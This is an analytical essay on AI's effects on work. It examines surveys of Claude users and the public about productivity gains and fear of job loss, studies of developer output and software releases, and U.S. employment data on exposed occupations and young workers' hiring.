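Company executives expect demand to make up for only part of the productivity gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The formula gives a fall of 0.6%, close to their own prediction. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. These changes are small, and neither group's predictions cover firms that don't exist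 yet.

The public debate is similarly uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses the label "the excited" for people who expect AI to create more opportunities for human labor than it eliminates, and names the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan as examples. It places Amodei among "the alarmed".

Some workers may be right to worry even when the number of jobs grows. Bick and colleagues explain that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while complementary tasks it doesn't perform tend to gain value. A developer who mainly writes code to order could lose out while the firm hires people who are good at learning what customers want. The respondents were talking about their own roles, so the total number of jobs in their field would not show whether their fears were justified.

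### Whether speedup causes the worry

The chart can't show whether people worry because AI has sped up their work. Programmers may be more likely than others to report both a large speedup and a job threat. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 programmers and 1,000 teachers, suppose 700 programmers and 200 teachers report a large speedup. If 9% of programmers and 3% of teachers report a job threat, whether or not their work has sped up, then 7.7% of all the people with a large speedup report a job threat, compared with 4.6% of the others, even though speedup makes no difference within either profession.

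Career stage may make the link between speedup and worry look weaker than it is. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that the time workers said AI saved them rose steeply with seniority. If the same is true of Claude users, many of those with the largest speedups are senior people, who worry less. Comparing people at the same career stage might then show a stronger link. In that case, larger speedups also probably don't explain why early-career respondents worry more.

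Claude's reading of the interviews could also create part of the pattern. If someone cheerfully said that AI now does most of their work in minutes, Claude could record a large speedup and mistakenly record a job threat too.

Worry could also lead to larger speedups, if people who fear for their jobs put more effort into learning to use AI. However, the users who delegated most to AI in Anthropic's June survey were optimistic about their job security.

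Researchers could see whether worry rises after a person's work speeds up by tracking the same Claude users over time and asking how secure they feel. Wilmers and colleagues tracked Anthropic's own employees over time and found that a person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The monthly Economic Index Survey would suit a similar study of Claude users, provided that enough of them answer it more than once.

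## What respondents said about productivity and who gains from it

About 55% of respondents described a clear gain in productivity from AI, 3% reported a negative or neutral effect, and the other 42% gave no clear sign either way. The average productivity score was 5.1 on Anthropic's seven-point scale, which corresponds to "substantially more productive". One fifth of respondents voiced concern about losing work to AI.

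### What an average of 5.1 means

Anthropic moved "no change" from 4, the midpoint of most seven-point scales, to 2 because nearly all the answers had scored 6 or 7 on its original scale. Scores from 3 to 7 now represent gains, from slight to transformative, which helps separate modest gains from huge ones. Someone who takes 4 as neutral will think 5.1 is a mild improvement, when it is 3.1 steps above no change out of a possible five. All losses score 1, whether AI slowed a person down a little or halved their output.

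The steps on the scale also differ in size. The respondent who finished a task in half the time doubled their speed and scored a 5, while the one who built a website in days instead of months worked more than ten times as fast and scored a 7. An average of such scores therefore can't be converted into a percentage gain in output.

The average leaves out the 42% who gave no clear sign of how AI had affected their productivity. If AI had made no difference to any of them, the average for all respondents would be 3.8, slightly below "moderately more productive". That assumption is pessimistic, since many of them may have gained but talked about something else.

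The questions probably raised the score. The interviewer asked whether AI had *ever* taken a step towards the respondent's vision, so many people will have described the best thing AI had done for them rather than what it did in a typical week. Someone who used AI to build one website in five days could score a 7 even if the rest of their work went no faster.

### Gains by pay and occupation

Anthropic divided respondents into four groups by the median American wage in their occupation. The best-paid quarter described the largest productivity gains, even when computer and mathematical occupations were excluded. This fits an earlier Economic Index finding that Claude cuts the time by a larger percentage for tasks that require more education.

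The lowest-paid quarter also described large gains, but some of these came from side projects. A customer service representative saved time at work by having AI adapt old replies to new customers, while a delivery driver's gains came from an online shop and a landscaper's from a music application. The driver's and landscaper's scores still count towards the averages for their occupations. We can't conclude that AI helps much with low-paid work without knowing how many low-paid respondents were describing side projects.

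The wages are also typical American wages for each respondent's occupation rather than the respondent's own earnings. A landscaper in Switzerland and one in India have the same wage in this analysis, so the result compares kinds of work and does not compare rich and poor people.

Management scored highest among occupational groups, followed by computer and mathematical work. Most of the "managers" were entrepreneurs building a business with Claude, many of them alone. Someone who runs a one-person company has to write the advertisements, check the contracts and set up the website, so Claude can help with many tasks that the head of a hospital department would mostly leave to colleagues. But even after Massenkoff and Huang removed these "solopreneurs", the remaining managers tied with computer and mathematical workers for the highest score.

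Those managers may not be using Claude for management tasks, either. In Anthropic's June survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but those tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

Scientists and lawyers reported the smallest productivity gains. Some lawyers doubted that AI could follow precise instructions. One had given it detailed rules for reading a legal document, "but it diverges every time". Mistakes can have serious consequences in both professions, so checking the output probably uses up much of the time saved.

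### New abilities and faster work

Among people who explicitly mentioned productivity effects, 48% described a gain in scope and 40% emphasized speed. In a typical example of scope, one respondent said, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer" (someone who builds both the visible part of a website and the software behind it). In an example of speed, an accountant cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. Fewer people mentioned quality or cost. Those who mentioned quality usually said AI let them check code or contracts more thoroughly. One respondent who mentioned cost couldn't afford a social media manager.

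The order changed when Anthropic asked about these gains directly. In the June survey, 86% of users reported gains in speed, 82% in scope and 69% in quality, while 27% said they saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. Most people apparently gain in both speed and scope, but in an open conversation they mention the more striking gain, such as building a first app rather than answering email faster.

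The sample may also have made gains in scope look more common than they are. The Decoder points out that people who use AI on their own are more likely to report new capabilities than employees whose company gave it to them to do their existing work faster.

A gain in scope is hard to value, which matters for anyone who counts it as new economic activity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses it to build a dashboard in a day instead of a week has worked five times as fast, but she has added little value if the dashboard hardly matters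 to her project. Similarly, the landscaper's application might have taken him years without Claude, but its value depends on whether anyone wants to use it.

### Who keeps the gains

About a quarter of respondents indicated who benefited from their higher productivity. Most named themselves and mentioned faster tasks, a wider range of work or more free time. Ten percent said employers or clients were asking for and receiving more work. Fewer said AI companies benefited, and fewer still thought AI would do more harm than good overall.

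These answers are a poor guide to who gains financially, because people notice their own free time but rarely see the lower price a customer pays or the extra profit an employer makes. The same gain can also benefit several parties. An analyst who finishes a report by noon and starts another may feel more capable, while the employer gets two reports for one day's salary. According to Platformer, a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers found that 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive than their peers, but only 52% linked AI to higher pay.

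Among early-career respondents, 60% said they benefited personally, compared with 80% of senior respondents. Business owners may account for much of this gap, because Claude counted running a business as a sign of seniority and owners keep what they earn. For example, if half of the senior group were owners and 95% of those owners said they benefited, the group would reach 80% even if only 65% of senior employees said the same.

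Anthropic acknowledges that the missing business users might be more likely to name their employer as the one who gains. Suppose 80% of people with personal accounts and 50% of people with business accounts would name themselves. A sample with equal numbers of both would give 65%, still a majority but a much smaller one. The lack of business accounts probably affects this result more than any other in the April report.

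### How well people judge their own speed

People are often wrong about how much time AI saves them. In the experiments for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Their predictions for working without AI were much more accurate (99 seconds, compared with a measured 94). They therefore expected AI to save almost a minute, but it saved about 8 seconds. These participants were predicting times for simple tasks, though, whereas the interview respondents were looking back on their work, some of it quite complex.

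Programmers in an earlier METR trial made a similar mistake. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers' estimates of its effect were about 40 percentage points too favorable, which implies they thought it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

That result was already out of date by the time of the interviews. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One didn't submit tasks that would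 take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the trial found.

### Output at one software company

Company records are one way to check self-reported productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product.

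The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could have caused some of that increase, so He and colleagues also compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of their coworkers in the same months. By their main estimate, AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Most of the increase came gradually, as people used the tools more.

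The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so it does not appear that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Some defects may take longer to show up than the study could track. He and his colleagues also regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

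The increase after adopting AI was largest among managers, at about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% among engineers of different ranks. He and colleagues think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. This gain in scope appears in company records, not only in what people say.

The employer got more work, as the 10% in the interviews described. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Anthropic gained too, as monthly spending on Claude Code, its programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Few interview respondents mentioned AI companies as beneficiaries, perhaps because people on individual plans never see bills like these.

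### From more code to finished software

Developers can write more code without finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the increases about five to seven months after adoption for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that work alongside the developer.

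| Output | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work on their own for long periods added still more code. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

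Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that code and human effort are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Their model gives the effect of extra code on the next stage of production:

Growth in the next stage's output = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

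A is the growth in the amount of code, θ is how strongly the next stage depends on it, and ρ is estimated at −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only about 26%, because people have no more time to review the code.

The developers' enthusiasm can therefore be justified even though releases rose only modestly, because a programmer who writes code three times as fast has good reason to report a large gain. Who benefits depends partly on how the company responds. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood suggests making teams smaller and moving resources to the later stages, which could mean retraining some developers or hiring other people.

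The least active quarter of developers gained the most from agents in percentage terms, with commits rising by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. This fits the large gains that people with side projects described in the interviews. But the release figures include only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, so they leave out anyone who released software for the first time.

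App stores do include such people. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores they studied, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need more than three months to discover the good ones. Demirer and colleagues measured use by downloads or ratings, so an app that the landscaper built only for himself would hardly count, however useful he found it.

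## What other surveys find about fear of job loss

In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, the share of people who fear or expect job losses from AI ranges from 4% to 83%, mostly because the questions differed. Some researchers asked about jobs in general and others about the respondent's own job, and some asked how worried people were while others asked for a forecast. The results also conflict on whether people who use AI more are more or less afraid, which is harder to explain.

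### Fear for jobs in general

In Anthropic's Public Record survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% were worried about AI causing job loss. YouGov collected the answers between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Job loss was the most common fear in every state. Becoming unable to think without AI came second (56%) and misinformation third (52%).

Respondents flagged harms on a list of 20 and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher, so the 64% includes people who were only mildly uneasy.

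The worry varied little between groups. Democrats (67%) were slightly more worried than Republicans (62%), and households without children (66%) more than those with children (59%). State figures ran from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, but each state's margin of error was between 2.6 and 9.1 points, so part of the ranking could be chance. Education mattered somewhat more. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic links this to its April finding because educated people's work overlaps more with what AI does. That may be right, but the item was about job loss in general, so an academic could choose it because she fears for her students.

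Two polls from October 2026, neither run by an AI company, found even more pessimism. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of American adults expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 68% expect most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle. Respondents to a poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the research company CivicScience expected AI to grow the economy but not add jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026).

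The 83% is a forecast, so comparing it with the 64% can't show that worry rose over the year. A retired person, for example, may be sure that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates but not worry about it.

Workers in the Elon poll were also more confident about themselves than about the labor market. Half were extremely or very confident they could adapt their skills for their current job, and two thirds were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. But 52% of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

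### Why a list gives a higher figure than a conversation

YouGov's 64% is more than three times the one fifth of Claude users who voiced concern about displacement in the December 2025 interviews. YouGov was still collecting answers when the interviews began, so a change in public opinion can't explain the difference.

Differences in who answered explain some of the gap. Claude users are familiar with AI, and in the Public Record survey only 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss. In the interviews, 24.6% of North American respondents raised jobs or the economy. These two groups are about as similar as the published figures allow, but their results still differ by 29 points.

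Much of the remaining gap is probably because choosing from a list takes little effort. A person who sees "job loss" on a screen only has to recognize the worry and click, and can select all 20 harms, while people in the interviews raised about two concerns on average. Someone who considers job loss the fifth-worst thing about AI would count as worried in the survey but probably wouldn't have mentioned it to the interviewer.

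A list of harms can also prompt worries that people did not have before reading it. For each of the 20 harms, even the least feared, at least a quarter of respondents expressed some concern. Some may have done so only out of politeness. So the results probably overstate how many people think much about job loss.

### Anxiety among professionals

The trial with 1,250 professionals falls between these two methods because participants had an open conversation about AI at work. In the general group, 55% were anxious about their future, while 41% felt secure and believed human skills were irreplaceable.

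A quarter of the anxious professionals set limits on how they used AI, like an educator who always wrote their own lesson plans. Another quarter had taken on new responsibilities or more specialized work. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was preparing to change trades. Anthropic found that only 8% of all the professionals were anxious and had no clear idea what to do about it.

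Of the two specialist groups, scientists generally did not fear displacement. They used AI mainly for reviewing literature, writing and coding, and in 79% of their interviews a lack of trust in AI was the main obstacle to using it more. Creative professionals worried about money throughout, even though 97% said AI saved them time. One creative director, who no longer hired a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day, said "my gain is another creative's loss". That photographer could have good reason to fear AI without ever having used it, so a survey that measures only people's own use would miss the cause of that fear.

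### What Claude users say when asked about their jobs

On April 22, 2026, the day it published its report on the interviews, Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey. Each month, Anthropic invites a small random group of users by email or by a banner in Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone with a personal account at least two weeks old can be chosen. Claude again asks the questions, this time about work. They cover changes people have noticed in their role or organization, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope the economy will look like in ten years.

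The June results cover about 9,700 people. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, because it could learn little from so few sessions about how a person uses Claude.

According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% of users said AI could already do 30% to 60% of their tasks entirely on its own, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose the highest band. The headline overstates this result, because the 51% of users in these three bands include some who may have meant only 35%. If answers in the 30% to 60% band were spread evenly, only about 29% of users would think AI could do half their work or more. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within the next year, about twice as many as thought it already could.

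Over a third of users thought their responsibilities were likely to change significantly within 12 months, while 10% thought they were likely to lose a job they wanted to keep. About 4% of users thought this loss was likely and named AI as a reason.

Anthropic notes that the 10% is slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in a year. But it adds that its respondents are mostly knowledge workers in stable employment, for whom 10% could be high. The comparison is also weak because the 10% is a share of people, while the job-loss figure is a rate of events. If 10% of respondents had a 70% chance of losing their job and everyone else had a 5% chance, 11.5% of all respondents would lose their jobs.

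Early-career respondents, who worried most about losing their job, also thought AI could do more of it. People in their first year of work estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years of experience. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, experienced workers were especially likely to name building trust and managing people. New workers seldom have these duties, so they may be right that AI can do more of their job.

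### Automation and optimism

Besides job security, Anthropic asked respondents how they expected AI to affect their pay, ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact over the next year. People who handed tasks over to Claude in a larger share of their sessions were more optimistic about these too, especially pay and finding a new job.

Compared with other respondents, the optimists believed AI could do more of their work, and they expected it to take over still more. But they were also more likely to say AI was raising the market value of their skills, as 57% of all respondents did. Someone who has AI write their code may see their job as deciding what to build, and may think that a person who can direct several AI agents is worth more than one who can only program.

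The more optimistic group in this result could also be the more fearful one. Anthropic compared how many people expected a positive effect, which groups those who expected no effect with those who expected harm. In an invented example, 30 of 100 light delegators expect AI to improve their job security, 60 expect no change and 10 expect AI to make it worse. Among 100 heavy delegators, 45 expect an improvement, 35 expect no change and 20 expect AI to make it worse. The heavy delegators are more optimistic by Anthropic's measure, but twice as many of them expect their job security to get worse.

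### Who the survey reached

Critics can fairly object to the survey's mix of occupations, and Anthropic itself says the sample is not representative of the general population. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Drivers, cooks and construction workers were underrepresented. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample. The average therefore mostly describes men who work in computing or management.

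This matters more for some results than for others. Suppose that 14% of computer and mathematical workers and 8% of everyone else thought they were likely to lose their job. The overall figure would be 9.8% in this survey and 8.2% in a sample with the same share of such workers as the American workforce. That difference is modest, but the sample provides weaker support for claims about how "workers" feel about delegating to AI. A programmer who hands work to Claude usually gets code they can test. An office clerk may have less control over what happens to the time saved, and the sample contains relatively few people in that position.

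Excluding infrequent users probably also made the sample more positive, since it left out anyone who tried Claude three times in May, found it useless or alarming, and stopped using it.

### How likely American workers think it is

Hartley and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would lose their own job to generative AI within two years, rather than how worried they were. They surveyed 25,146 people, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work, in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The four economists, from the University of Texas at Austin, the World Bank, the RAND Corporation and the University of Michigan, wrote the paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization.

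On average, workers put their risk of job loss at 20%. The average was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Answers varied widely: 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%, while 10% of users put it above 50%. A fairly small group with high estimates raises the average, so the typical worker's estimate is below 20%.

The paper and the Economic Index Survey find similar levels of fear, given that the paper's figure covers twice as long a period. One in ten American AI users thinks it more likely than not that AI will take their job within two years, and about one in 25 Claude users expects to lose theirs within one year and names AI as a reason. Both shares are much lower than the 64% who flagged job loss on a list.

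The 20% average looks too high next to people's other expectations. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers gave a 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason. Over two years that would be about 24%, if the risk were the same and independent each year. AI alone would then account for more than four fifths of all the job loss workers expect. Workers may have become more fearful since 2024, but people also tend to think harder about a danger when asked about it specifically.

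The table shows how much the figures depend on the question.

| Source | Question or setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 81,000 interviews | Open conversation about AI in general | About 20% voiced displacement concern |
| Anthropic, trial with professionals | Open conversation about AI at work | 55% anxious about their future |
| Anthropic, Public Record | List of 20 possible harms | 64% at least somewhat worried about job loss |
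| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Forecast for jobs in general | 83% expect a net loss |
| Anthropic, Economic Index Survey | Losing one's own job within a year, for any reason | 10% consider it likely |
| Hartley and colleagues | Chance of losing one's own job to AI within two years | 20% on average |

### Whether using AI makes people more or less afraid

In the Public Record survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, while non-users put theirs at 18%. Among users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even within broad occupational groups. The Economic Index Survey partly agrees with the Public Record survey, since the people who delegated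 most to AI were the most optimistic. In the Elon poll, 80% of adults who had used a chatbot in the past week expected a net loss of jobs, close to the 83% of all adults who did.

The first two results can be reconciled because one is about job loss in general and the other is about the respondent's own job. A roofer who has never used AI may see no risk to his own job but still select job loss from a list of concerns because his daughter is an accountant. If the non-users in the two surveys were similar, at least 23% of them both worried about job loss and put their own risk below 5%, since 70% did the first and 53% did the second. Non-users often have jobs that AI can't do, which would make them less afraid for themselves but not for others.

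This can't be the whole explanation, because people who expect a lot from AI don't always express less fear when asked about society. Sacher and colleagues compared American adults with Anthropic's staff, and had the polling company Morning Consult survey the public in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. American workers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up an average of 28% of their hours, while the staff expected 75%. Among those who already used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that a task took them a quarter of the time or less with AI.

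In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If heavy use convinces people that AI is capable, it should therefore make them more pessimistic about employment. But The Public Record shows that daily users are less worried about job loss, although that is not quite the same as expecting less unemployment.

Anthropic suggests two reasons why daily users might worry less: they learn to work with AI instead of being replaced by it, and they see its limitations. In its June results, the people who delegated most thought AI could do more of their job, which is evidence against the second reason. They also thought their skills were gaining value, which fits the first reason better.

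### Occupation and education

Occupation explains part of the gap that Hartley and colleagues found between users and non-users, because people in exposed occupations use AI more and also give a higher chance of losing their job to it. A change in mood over the year could also make the gap look larger or smaller than it was, because the researchers asked users the question from the second wave onwards but asked non-users only in March 2026.

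The 3.2-point result is stronger evidence because it compares similar users. Its margin of error is about 0.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the effect is small for most people. The median user worked with AI for five hours a week, which at this rate adds 1.6 points.

The occupational groups are also broad. Within the computer and mathematical group, the average estimate among those who used AI was 26% for software developers, 14% for data scientists and 12% for database administrators. The last two averages are very rough, because the whole survey included only 15 data scientists and 22 database and network administrators. Still, if developers spend more hours with AI than database administrators and also have more to fear from it, hours and fear would rise together within the group even if using AI had no effect on fear.

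Education makes the Public Record result more puzzling. In the first wave of the survey by Hartley and colleagues, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used AI at work, compared with roughly a fifth of those without a college degree. Highly educated people are also more worried about job loss. Based on education alone, we would expect daily users to be more worried than non-users, but they are 16 points less worried. Comparing people with the same education would probably widen the gap.

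### Who chooses to use AI

The Public Record contains a better clue to why daily users worry less about losing jobs. They were also less worried about becoming dependent on AI (46% to 62%), the same 16-point gap as for job loss. Finding that AI can't do their jobs would give workers a reason to worry less about losing them, but not about forgetting how to think. Since the gap is the same for both fears, it seems likely that people who are relaxed about AI in general are more willing to use it every day.

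The heaviest users fit this account. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both for work and in their personal lives, and they worried less than the general public about every harm on the list. Nearly two thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects that outlook.

The link between delegation and optimism in the June survey may have the same cause. Anthropic checked how long people had used Claude, which it treats as a rough sign of enthusiasm, but this is a weak test. People who signed up in the same month can differ a lot in how much they like AI, and those who like it more will probably delegate more and expect better things from it.

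Selection could work the other way in the survey by Hartley and colleagues. They note that companies increasingly consider employees' AI use in annual performance reviews, which has led to concerns that workers are training their own replacements. If employers push AI most where they plan to cut costs, many of the people who spend the most hours with it will have jobs that really are at risk.

The link between hours and perceived risk may also come from how people answered the survey. Respondents entered both their weekly hours and their chance of losing their job as numbers. Someone who answers carelessly, or who tends to pick high numbers, will report both many hours and a high risk. Attention checks catch only some of these people. Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring delegation from people's sessions.

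### Likely job loss and bearable job loss

AI users may also think job loss is more likely than non-users do, yet worry about it less, because worry depends on how bad the loss would be. Suppose a marketing manager who uses AI every day thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job within two years, but expects to find another in three months. A bookkeeper who never uses AI thinks his chance is only 10%, but expects to be out of work for a year. Her expected loss is 0.6 months of work and his is 1.2, so he has more reason to worry although his risk is half as high. She would count as the more fearful of the two in Hartley and colleagues' survey, but he probably would in the Public Record.

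The June survey gives this idea some support, since the ability to find a new job was one of the two things heavy delegators were most optimistic about. Anthropic could test the idea with the answers it already has, because its respondents rated both how likely they were to lose their job and how AI would affect their chances of finding another. If heavy delegators consider job loss just as likely as other users do but are more confident of finding new work, they are as aware of the danger as other users and better placed to deal with it.

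## What employment data show about exposed occupations

In the United States, workers in the occupations where Claude does the most work have not become noticeably more likely to be unemployed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Young people seem to have more trouble getting hired into those occupations, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Nearly all the evidence is American, while about 70% of the interviewees lived outside North America.

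### Unemployment among exposed workers

In March 2026, seven weeks before the report on the interviews, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official U.S. unemployment rate. Unemployed people tell the survey what their last job was, so the researchers could match them to the observed exposure of that occupation. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations score zero.

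Comparing the two unemployment rates directly would show little, because cooks and bartenders lose jobs more often than financial analysts with or without AI. Massenkoff and McCrory instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's rate changed:

Estimated effect = change in the exposed group's rate − change in the unexposed group's rate

In a hypothetical example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 3.5% in the exposed group and from 5% to 5.3% in the other, the estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points. A recession or harm from AI that raised unemployment equally in both groups would not change the estimate. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a parallel rise to AI.

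They found that unemployment in the exposed group had risen very slightly relative to the other group, by an amount they could not distinguish from zero. They found no increase when they set the cutoff for "exposed" anywhere from the top half to the top 5%, and no clear effect among workers aged 22 to 25 or when they used unemployment insurance claims instead of survey answers.

The researchers roughly estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The most exposed quarter of the American labor force is around 40 million people, so AI could have put up to 400,000 of them out of work without a clear sign in these data. The method would have detected a doubling of their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%, similar to the doubling of the national rate during the recession of 2007 to 2009.

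The employment data are a fairly coarse test of the fears in the interviews. Probably 6% to 9% of respondents in the most exposed quarter reported a job threat. Massenkoff and McCrory would have noticed if the same share of exposed American workers had lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, but probably not if only a tenth as many had.

### Layoffs, claims and job postings

Hartley and colleagues, who found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average, also used online job postings and the same household survey to check whether jobs were disappearing. They compared occupations by their degree of exposure to AI instead of splitting them into two groups. In more exposed occupations, postings fell slightly and moves from work into unemployment rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error were narrow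 enough to rule out large-scale displacement.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears have not come true. It is too early to say that about the forecasts, because the researchers first asked workers in 2025 how likely they were to lose their job to AI within two years, and the paper appeared in July 2026. But the average forecast of 20% looks too high. If that risk were spread evenly over the two years, about one worker in ten would lose their job to AI in the first year, which would be hard to miss.

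Hartley and colleagues say that work on job postings by Audoly and others agrees with theirs. They also cite a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues as agreeing with their finding on layoffs, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) lists that study among those that observe effects in exposed occupations. These descriptions could both be accurate if claims changed in some exposed occupations but not in exposed work as a whole.

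Unemployment claims data cover everyone who files, so small changes are easier to see than in a survey. But people can only file after losing a job, so the data exclude graduates who were never hired, and most freelancers don't qualify. In the California study, the most exposed quarter of claims also includes many people whose work AI barely affects, which could hide a real effect on programmers.

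Hartley and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several other large companies that have given AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat because he thinks it could not do the jobs that were cut until December 2025. Whatever their cause, these layoffs have not been large enough to measurably raise unemployment among exposed workers in general.

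### Hiring of young workers

The comparison of unemployment rates leaves out many people looking for their first job, so Massenkoff and McCrory counted job starts. The household survey interviews the same people several months in a row, which shows who has a job they did not have the month before.

About 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to lag in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022. The rate did not fall in this way for workers over 25.

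Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14% fall as just barely statistically significant. By the usual standard, that implies a plausible range from almost no fall to one of about 28%. They had also tested several other outcomes and groups without finding anything, and each extra test makes it more likely that one result will appear significant by chance. Even if the fall is real, the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than they record whether someone has a job.

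TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of this result on March 8, three days after the paper came out, because the labels for the two groups were swapped. The original chart appeared to show that young people were having trouble getting hired as cooks and bartenders. The labeling mistake should not affect the 14% estimate.

Larger and more detailed data come from ADP, a company that processes payrolls for millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and they were still present when the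 researchers left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home.

The 16% comes from comparing exposed and unexposed staff within the same company, so a hiring freeze that affects both groups equally cancels out. This addresses the objection that software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which reports that the gap had widened to 19%. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese article on the revision by 冷眸 (2026), reports that the gap was about 15% in July 2025 and that the change came mainly from less hiring, not layoffs.

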